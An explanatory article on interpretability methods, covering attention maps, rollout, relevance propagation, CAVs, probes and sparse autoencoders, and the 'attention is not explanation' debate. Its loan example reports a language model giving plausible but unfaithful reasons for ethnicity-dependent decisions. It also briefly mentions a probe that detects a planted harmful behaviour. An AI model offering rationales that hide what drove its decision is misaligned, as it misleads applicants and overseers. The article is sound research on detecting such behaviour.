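# Attention Maps and Concept Activation Vectors as Explanations of Large AI Models

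## What is inside a large model and what counts as explaining it

Attention maps and concept activation vectors are two methods for explaining what a neural network does. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an X-ray image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Large networks have billions of these numbers, too many for a person to understand by reading them. An attention map is a picture of how heavily a model draws on each part of an input at a given step. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the numbers the model computes internally that represents an idea people can name, such as "striped" or "deception". Both methods belong to interpretability, the field that studies what models learn and why they behave as they do.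 Attention maps spread after 2017, when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, appeared. CAVs date from 2018.

A loan application shows what people might want from an explanation of a model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of invented applications that differed in a single attribute. One applicant is Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, with an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567, who wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected the version that described him as Caucasian. It wrote that the income was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When "African American" replaced "Caucasian", it approved the loan and called the same income strong. One pair proves little because these models' answers are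 partly random, but over 1,490 inputs the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for the minority version. Where the decision flipped, the model cited ethnicity as a reason only 1.7% of the time.

Suppose Thompson asks why the model turned him down. An attention map would show him his application with each word shaded according to the weight it received as the model produced its decision. A CAV would show him whether the model's internal numbers contain a direction that separates Caucasian from African American applicants, and whether a small step in that direction raises or lowers the score for approval. He could not run either test himself, because both require access to the model's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that outsiders often lack this access.

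### From words to a verdict

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each performing one round of computation. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 96 layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Most explanations of a single decision start from activations because they are computed anew for each input, while the numbers set in training stay the same.

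At each token position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a so-called MLP (multi-layer perceptron), so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

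$$h_\ell = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a$ and $m$ are what the attention layers and the MLPs have added. Because these terms are summed, researchers can ask how much any one of them contributed to the result, which makes the transformer unusually easy to analyze.

The MLP works on each token position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head gives every position it can draw on an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1. At the last word of Thompson's application, one head might give 0.6 to "janitor", 0.3 to the income figure and the remainder to everything else, then copy information from those positions in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues show that separate sets of numbers determine where a head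 gathers information and what it copies. An attention map shows only where the head gathers information. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "janitor" also holds information that earlier heads brought in from other words, so a head that gives that position a heavy weight may be copying information about those other words.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used logits to study a language model's mortgage decisions. They blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, took the token with the higher logit as the decision, and used the gap between the two logits as a measure of the model's confidence. A gap of 1 in favour of "A" corresponds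 to a 73% probability of approval, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

A gradient measures how fast an output score changes as a single number earlier in the computation changes. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "approve" by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. Calculating the gradient for every pixel of an input image produces a saliency map, which shows the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Gradients are reliable only for small changes, so they are a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

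An activation is a list of several thousand numbers that locates a point in a space, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, and adding it to an activation moves the point. The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the difference in means. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one carried a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each application and averaged the differences within pairs. This method assumes that the model stores the concept along a straight line. Barez and colleagues find that assumption useful for many concepts but false for some.

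### Plausible and faithful explanations

The model has already written an explanation for Thompson. It is coherent and cites facts from his file, and a loan officer might well accept it. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the distinction in 2020 and treats the two properties as independent.

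The model's reasons are plausible but, on the evidence, appear unfaithful. Doubts about a janitor's income cannot explain why approval rates differ between applications with the same incomes. This conclusion holds only to the extent that the rewriting changed only ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check the variations for other differences, but they acknowledge that it may have missed some.

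Pictures can mislead in the same way. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels. The network classified digits no better than chance, yet most of the saliency methods they tried still produced a sensible-looking outline of a zero, much like the one produced for a properly trained network. Only two methods passed all the checks. Later work found that some combinations of network and task produce explanation-like pictures almost regardless of training, so the result does not mean that the methods ignore training everywhere. Still, a viewer with one picture and no comparison cannot tell whether that picture depends on what the network learned.

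An explanation can also fail because people can't read it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems in which one network describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds it from the description. The two networks could develop a private code that preserves the information perfectly but that no human can read.

Professionals have their own reasons to like plausible explanations. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions, and a convincing explanation serves that purpose whether or not it is true. Asking doctors if an explanation looks right therefore tests plausibility, when the property that matters is faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) relays Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness, unlike plausibility,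 can be evaluated without human judgement.

Explanations of large models are still hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to check them against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models. At a minimum, a test must be able to count against the explanation, a requirement that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes from the philosophy of science. One way to meet it is to use the explanation to predict what will happen when something in the model changes.

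### Observation and intervention

Researchers can study a model by observation, which means recording attention weights or activations and looking for patterns, or by intervention, which means changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how research on attention moved from observation to intervention. Early studies mapped what heads attended to, and later ones switched heads off and measured the loss in performance.

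The mortgage experiment shows why the difference matters. Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England ran their main tests on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters and 48 layers. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, so an audit of its outputs would have found nothing. But the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. This observation could mean either that the model carries information about race that can affect its decisions, or that the numbers drift apart harmlessly.

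To find out, Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference to the residual stream of 32 approved applications with White-associated names. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly every approval into a denial, while adding it in early or late layers had little effect. The direction can therefore change decisions, but the matching approval rates suggest that it mostly does not in ordinary use. The natural difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so the enlarged one is about 40%, far more than swapping a name would ever cause. Size alone probably does not explain the denials, though, because pushing in the opposite direction on applications with Black-associated names had much less effect.

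Changing one word in Thompson's application is also an intervention, but on the input rather than the internals. It needs no special access and gives good evidence that the word matters. It doesn't show how the model gets from the word to the verdict, and it can only test attributes that somebody thought to vary.

### One decision or a whole class

In the mortgage experiment, the two applications got different decisions in 22 of 1,500 pairs. In 12 of these, only the applicant with the White-associated name got the loan, and in 10, only the applicant with the Black-associated name did. These cases nearly cancel out, so the approval rates for the two groups are almost equal. But the name determined the decision in each of the 22 pairs, because the procedure picked the higher logit and nothing else in the file had changed.

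An explanation of one output and an explanation of a whole class can both be correct and still seem to disagree. A basic attention map explains a single input. So does LIME, a widely used method that makes small changes to one input and fits a simple model to the results (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). CAVs usually describe a class. The standard summary, the TCAV score, is the fraction of a class's inputs for which a small step along the CAV raises the class's output. A bank's auditor would want this class-level figure. Thompson wants an explanation of his own case, and a score of 0.8 for applicants in general does not tell him whether he is among the 80% for whom the step raises the output.

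### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Two other tools work on the same activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and leaves the model under study unchanged. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers placed in a network's hidden layers. The weights form a list as long as the activation, so they also define a direction, and a CAV is a direction of this kind. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues report one that distinguished inputs that triggered a deliberately planted harmful behaviour from those that did not, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. A flexible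 enough probe can even learn random labels, so careful researchers train a second probe on such labels and report how much better the real one does.

A probe finds only concepts that somebody has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called features, without human labels. An SAE is a network trained to reproduce each activation as closely as possible as a sum of only a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, often respond to several unrelated things. People or other language models name each feature by reading the inputs that activate it most. Tripathy and Buckmann applied SAEs with about 16,000 features to their mortgage applications and found no feature for race, even though adding the averaged difference had overturned decisions. They suspect that the information is spread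 over many features or that the dictionaries were too small. Either way, failing to find a concept with an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### What to ask of an explanation

A person given an explanation of a model's output can ask what the method measures, whether the model uses what is measured, and whether they can act on the answer. An attention map measures how each attention head divides its weight among the positions it gathers information from. A CAV is a direction in the model's activations, fitted to examples that someone chose. Neither shows whether the model uses what is measured, and finding out generally requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues use more detailed criteria, including whether a finding holds under a different random seed or a paraphrased input, and how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained.

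Finding out whether people can act on an explanation requires tests with people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such test, which checks whether readers of an explanation can predict the model's behaviour. Even a usable explanation has little value if it is unfaithful. Thompson, told that his income looked suspicious, knows to send in his payslips. But if the word "Caucasian" tipped the decision, the payslips may change nothing, and he would have been better off filing a complaint.

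## How attention maps are computed, drawn and combined

Drawing one head's attention map for Thompson's loan application takes no new calculation, because the model computes the attention weights every time it processes the text. Combining the heads into one map for the whole model requires judgement. A model may have thousands of heads, and different ways of merging them can give different maps of the same decision.

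### Queries, keys and values

The formula comes from Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) sets out the parts of the attention computation. Each head multiplies the activation at every position by each of three learned tables of numbers, which gives three lists called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, and the key like a label that may match it. The value is the content that the head copies. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions.

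To score a match, the head multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query, so that scores don't grow just because queries and keys have more entries. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. In most text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, whereas in BERT, a 2018 model from Google, it can draw on every position.

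Suppose at the last word of Thompson's application, a head's scaled scores for "janitor", the income figure and "Dayton" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

| Word | Scaled score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
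|---|---|---|---|---|
| "janitor" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| income figure | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| "Dayton" | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

An attention map would shade "janitor" darkest, even though that word contributes least to the head's output. Most of what the head copies comes from the income figure. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* to map the length of each contribution vector instead of the attention weight. They measure this length after the head has converted the value vector into the form it adds to the residual stream.

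The size of this correction depends on the word. In BERT, the lengths of the converted values typically varied by about 22% around their average, so the correction is modest for many words. It is large for the separator, a marker at the end of each passage in BERT's input. The separator tended to have its shortest values where it received its largest weights (rank correlation −0.69). Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter values than rare words but no lower attention weights, so a map of weights alone would not show this difference.

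Length does not measure direction, so it cannot show that two contributions of length 0.49 cancel out when they point in opposite directions, or whether either one makes "approve" more or less likely.

### Lines, grids and heatmaps

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, the best-known tool for looking at individual heads. BertViz can draw lines between words, thicker where the weight is larger, or show every head as a thumbnail in a grid with one row per layer. A closer view shows the query and key numbers that produce a single weight. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 maps. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 16,128 heads, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can inspect that many maps for each decision. *AttentionViz*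 (2023) plots queries and keys in the same space to give an overview of what many heads do.

Vig used BertViz to look for gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. After the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", "She" attended strongly to "nurse" in one head, while "He" attended more to "doctor". This shows where a bias might enter the model, but the evidence comes from only one head and one pair of sentences.

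In vision transformers, the tokens are square patches of an image. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. An extra classification token gathers information from the patches, and its final activation determines the class. According to *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024), early heatmaps coloured the image by the last layer's raw attention weights. Each patch has only one weight, so any finer detail in these heatmaps comes from smoothing between patches.

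Much of the early interest in attention maps concerned grammar. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT as a simple parser. For each word, the other word to which the head gave the most weight was taken as its prediction. Although BERT had not been trained on labelled grammar, one head matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for always picking the word at a fixed distance. Another matched words such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7%.

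These were the best heads for each relation, and some scored high largely because their tasks were easy. A head that linked particles (the "up" in "give up") to their verbs was right 99.1% of the time, but always choosing the preceding word scored 91.4%. Across all relations, the best single head reached only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for a simple rule of this kind. The maps show that some heads' weights line up with grammar, but they don't show that BERT depends on those heads.

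### Attention sinks

Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separators, even though they carry no meaning. In modern language models, much of the attention similarly goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 405B, this token received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by the mismatch between how much attention they receive and how little information they carry.

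The name comes from Xiao and colleagues, who were trying to save memory by discarding the oldest tokens of a long text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the model's predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens were gone, and that keeping just four of them restored the quality of the predictions. The model evidently depended on these tokens for something other than their meaning.

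The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts that weight on a token with a very short value vector, it copies almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues show this in Google's Gemma 7B, where one head responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest. BERT's attention to separators fits the same explanation, since Clark and colleagues calculated that changing it would barely affect the output from layer 5 onwards.

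Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax models need a sink for some tasks. The proof uses a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave ordinary tokens substantial weight when there is no trigger, it would have to shrink their values to almost nothing to output zero, and then it could not output their average when the trigger appears. So as the model's error approaches zero, nearly all the weight must go to the first token whenever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink occurs in at least one layer and at one position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 solves the task without a sink.

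Barbero and colleagues suggest another reason large models might need many idle heads, which is that repeated mixing by attention layers makes positions hard to tell apart. When they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further if they had removed the start marker. Sinks were also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

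The first token becomes an attention sink because it can attend only to itself, so attention never averages its value with those of other tokens. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the effects in Llama 2 7B. The lack of averaging makes the token statistically different from the others, an early MLP turns this difference into enormous values in a few entries of the activation, and in the next layer these values dominate the match between queries and keys. When they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it also became a sink.

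That chain is one of several ways sinks can form. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that sinks in GPT-2 depend on the code that marks a token's position. Giving the first token the code for position 2 cut the average attention to the first token from 0.56 to 0.02. But each part of the mechanism they found is missing from some other model that still has sinks. For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with altered designs. One change reduced the largest activations from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the share of sinks only from 46.0% to 44.7%. So very large activations help produce sinks in some models but are not necessary for them. The size of each head mattered more. With 8 numbers per head instead of 128, the share of sinks fell to 4.1%.

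Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that activations change shape about two to three layers before a sink appears in an attention map. Editing that shape weakened later sinks in two models and strengthened them in a third, so the change has a causal effect on sinks, but the direction of the effect varies by model.

Some researchers think that sinks store information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input. This cannot be true in any strong sense of the first token in an ordinary text model, because that token receives no information from later tokens. The idea is more plausible for vision transformers, where sinks form on background patches that can receive information from the entire image.

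If an attention map includes the sink, the other weights are hard to see. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out tokens without content, which in the translation model it studies are language tags and punctuation. But filtering can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the start marker, 0.15 to "janitor" and 0.05 to other words. Removing the marker and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises "janitor" to 0.75, so a nearly idle head appears to focus on Thompson's job.

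Newer designs change what the maps look like. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a gate can shrink a head's output, and the resulting models have no attention sinks. A head whose output is suppressed might spread its weight over ordinary words, and a map of the weights would not show the suppression. Giving heads an artificial sink is less effective, and in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) many heads still used the first token as a sink.

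### Combining layers with rollout and flow

Because positions in later layers hold information from many words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the original words. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. They then average the result $A_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what each position keeps in its own residual stream. The simpler method, attention rollout, multiplies the layers together:

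$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself. The second token divides its attention between the first token and itself as [0.6, 0.4] in layer 1 and [0.2, 0.8] in layer 2. Averaging each pair with [0, 1] gives [0.3, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.9]. Information from the first token can reach the second in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or reach it in layer 2, which contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Rollout adds these to give the first token 0.37, whereas the attention in layer 2 alone gives it 0.2.

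Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the first token's two routes carry 0.3 and 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.4. The second token gets 0.7. The scores add up to more than 1 because attention flow computes each token's maximum separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the maps. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They did not find the same improvement in a compact version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. There, they compared the maps with gradients, and all three correlations were between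 0.09 and 0.14.

Rollout and flow both suit text-generating models poorly, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. In the example, any share that reaches the first token stays there, so that token's total can only grow. Ten more layers like the second would raise it from 0.37 to 0.78, regardless of the word's meaning. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout also gave distorted results when tested on a generative model, but there the large false highlights fell on the last two patches of an image. It also rules out flow for large language models because it requires too much computation. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, making a text ten times longer multiplies the computation by 100 for rollout and by 10,000 for flow.

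The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also an assumption, since attention in a real layer may add a great deal to the stream or almost nothing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the activations change. Rollout also gives the same map for every possible output (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026), so Thompson would get identical maps for "approve" and "deny".

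### Adding gradients and relevance

Gradients can tie a map to a particular output. One method, Grad-SAM, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero and averages over all heads and layers. Suppose the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example have gradients of −1, 2 and 0.5 for "approve". The products are −0.67, 0.48 and 0.045. Setting the negative gradient to zero removes "janitor" from the map, even though it had the strongest effect of the three, because that effect was against approval. A separate map for "deny" might show it.

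Chefer and colleagues published two influential methods of this kind in 2021. One combines attention gradients with relevance propagation, described below, and the other multiplies attention weights by gradients and accumulates the results across layers, much as rollout does. Later work has mostly changed how these components are combined. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight some heads more than others. Eggen and colleagues use gradient-weighted attention to compute Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total fairly among contributors. The division is fair with respect to the attention scores, so it explains the output only as well as those scores do.

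Mehri and colleagues found that many rollout-based methods performed poorly on vision transformers because multiplying small numbers over many layers left values close to zero. One such method produced nearly blank maps for a standard model and did worse than random. They instead calculate a separate map starting from each layer in the upper half of the network and add these maps up. This improved several methods, although the best choice still varied with the model and the test.

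Relevance propagation starts with an output score, such as a logit of 3 for "approve", and divides it among the parts of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this for each layer down to the input words. The total stays roughly the same, and parts can be negative, so the income might end up with +4 and the credit score with −1. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, supplies rules for passing relevance through the softmax and the multiplications inside attention. A variant, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed, so it accounts for what a head copied but not for why the head gave its weight to those words.

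Such maps can pick up sensible patterns. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) applied relevance propagation to a French language model that sorted 1,000 newspaper articles into news and opinion. The resulting maps highlighted reported speech and references to time in news, and first-person pronouns and expressive punctuation in opinion. The researchers call these attention maps, although they show relevance scores rather than attention weights, so readers need to check which of the two an "attention map" shows.

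### MLPs and the sign of an effect

Attention maps leave out the MLPs, which can transform or erase the information at a position. If an MLP combined "janitor" with a high income into something like "possible fraud", rollout would show only that both words had reached that position. The omitted contribution can be large. Sun and colleagues show that a single early MLP in Llama 2 7B writes values hundreds of times larger than those the middle layers add to the same entries.

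In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) combine MLPs and attention in one calculation by treating both as lookups that select some entries from a list and add them up. The entries are positions for an attention head and neurons for an MLP. Their method, UNPACK, holds the selections fixed for a given input and passes credit back from the output to the words, without gradients. They object that relevance propagation gives different scores under different rules, with no way to tell which rule is better. UNPACK needs fewer rules, but it also involves choices, such as giving queries, keys and values equal shares of the credit.

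| Map | Includes MLPs | Shows the sign of an effect | Specific to one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | No | No |
| Attention times value length | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | No | No | No |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Only through the gradients | Usually positive effects only | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNPACK | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A signed map that includes the MLPs still shows contributions, which can differ from causes. When Chen and colleagues applied UNPACK to a task whose mechanism was already known, parts of the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including those with the task removed. The parts that performed the task received much less credit on those prompts. A single map of Thompson's application could not separate these two kinds of credit, but comparing it with a map of the same application with one word changed might.

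## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

If the bank sends Thompson an attention map in which "janitor" is the darkest word, he will probably conclude that the bank denied his loan because of his job. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether such a map supports that conclusion. The first experiments used small networks with one or two attention layers, so researchers did not have to decide how to merge thousands of heads.

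### Two properties of a faithful map

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied a BiLSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry information forward, and a BiLSTM does this in both directions. It produces one activation per word, and each activation can hold information from the whole text. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these activations, and a final layer uses that average to make the prediction.

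They trained such networks on seven tasks with two possible answers: two on sentiment, two on the topics of news articles and forum posts, two on diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, and one on tweets about side effects of drugs. They also trained networks to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

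They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the recurrent classifiers, the average ranged from 0.08 in one class of forum posts to 0.47 in one class of discharge notes. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.47 means that the rankings put about 74% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.08 means 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ranking words by how much the output changed when each was deleted, instead of by gradient, gave similar figures, from 0.05 to 0.44.

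The result depended heavily on whether the layer before attention mixed information from different words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately, average tau on the same classification tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. The weights therefore rank words fairly well only when each activation stands for a single word. Jain and Wallace did not test transformers, but transformers mix words in every attention layer, so there is little reason to expect their raw weights to rank words better than those of the recurrent models.

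A review that calls a film a waste of time illustrates the other property. The network scored the review 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. For this review, tau between the weights and the gradients was 0.29.

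Jain and Wallace ran the same search on the other texts, looking for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that differed by close to the maximum possible amount. One exception was the discharge notes that the network classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspect that those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

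Such different weights can give nearly the same output when the activations they average are similar. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread information about the reviewer's disappointment across the words, so that one entry of the activation is 5.0 at "waste" and 5.1 at "was". Weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.1 on "was" give an average of 5.01, and swapping them gives 5.09.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and word deletion are not the true measure of importance either, and that tau counts every pair of words, including pairs of irrelevant words whose order is just noise. Still, gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that the network's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

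### Erasing the largest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the activations entering the attention layer, regardless of how those activations relate to the original words. Its classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. For each text, Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed.

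Erasing the item with the largest attention weight did not change the decision in the vast majority of cases, even in models that typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. Some decisions probably stayed the same because another sentence made the same point. The weights did carry some information, since erasing the top item usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one. But even when the two items' weights differed by as much as 0.4, the effects of erasing them were often almost equal.

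Serrano and Smith then erased items from the top of the ranking downwards until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients in 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In ten of these models, gradients needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts where gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, attention generally did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results.

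Many models also did not change their decision until most of the items had been removed. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, observed the same in a standard recurrent network, and obtained a more faithful ranking by modifying the network. They also note that a change this late can be reasonable. A model has to read two sentences in full to judge whether they are paraphrases, so no small set of words should determine the answer.

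### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, challenged Jain and Wallace with four tests on the same kind of recurrent classifier. They first trained networks that had to give every word equal weight. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a task does not need attention if equal weights do nearly as well, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They therefore dropped the news articles and forum posts.

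A network trained with equal weights can learn to compensate for them, so a small loss in this test does not show that a network trained with attention ignores its weights. To separate these possibilities, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also imposes equal weights on networks that have already learned their own. On some tasks, this lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, while training with equal weights lowered it by about 10. On others, training with equal weights lowered accuracy by only about half a point on average.

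Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The maps stayed similar on short sentences about films but varied widely on notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also singles out the diabetes notes for unstable attention. Because of this instability, a map describes one trained network and not the task in general. It can still be faithful to that network, since two networks may rely on different words.

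The third test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately and has to combine the words in the given proportions. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve its predictions. The table shows the network's F1 scores, including those with weights from the fourth test, described below.

| Weights the simple network used | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
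|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. This does not show that the recurrent network's own prediction depended on those words. The location of "waste" would help any classifier of film reviews, even if the recurrent network based its prediction on traces of that word in other activations.

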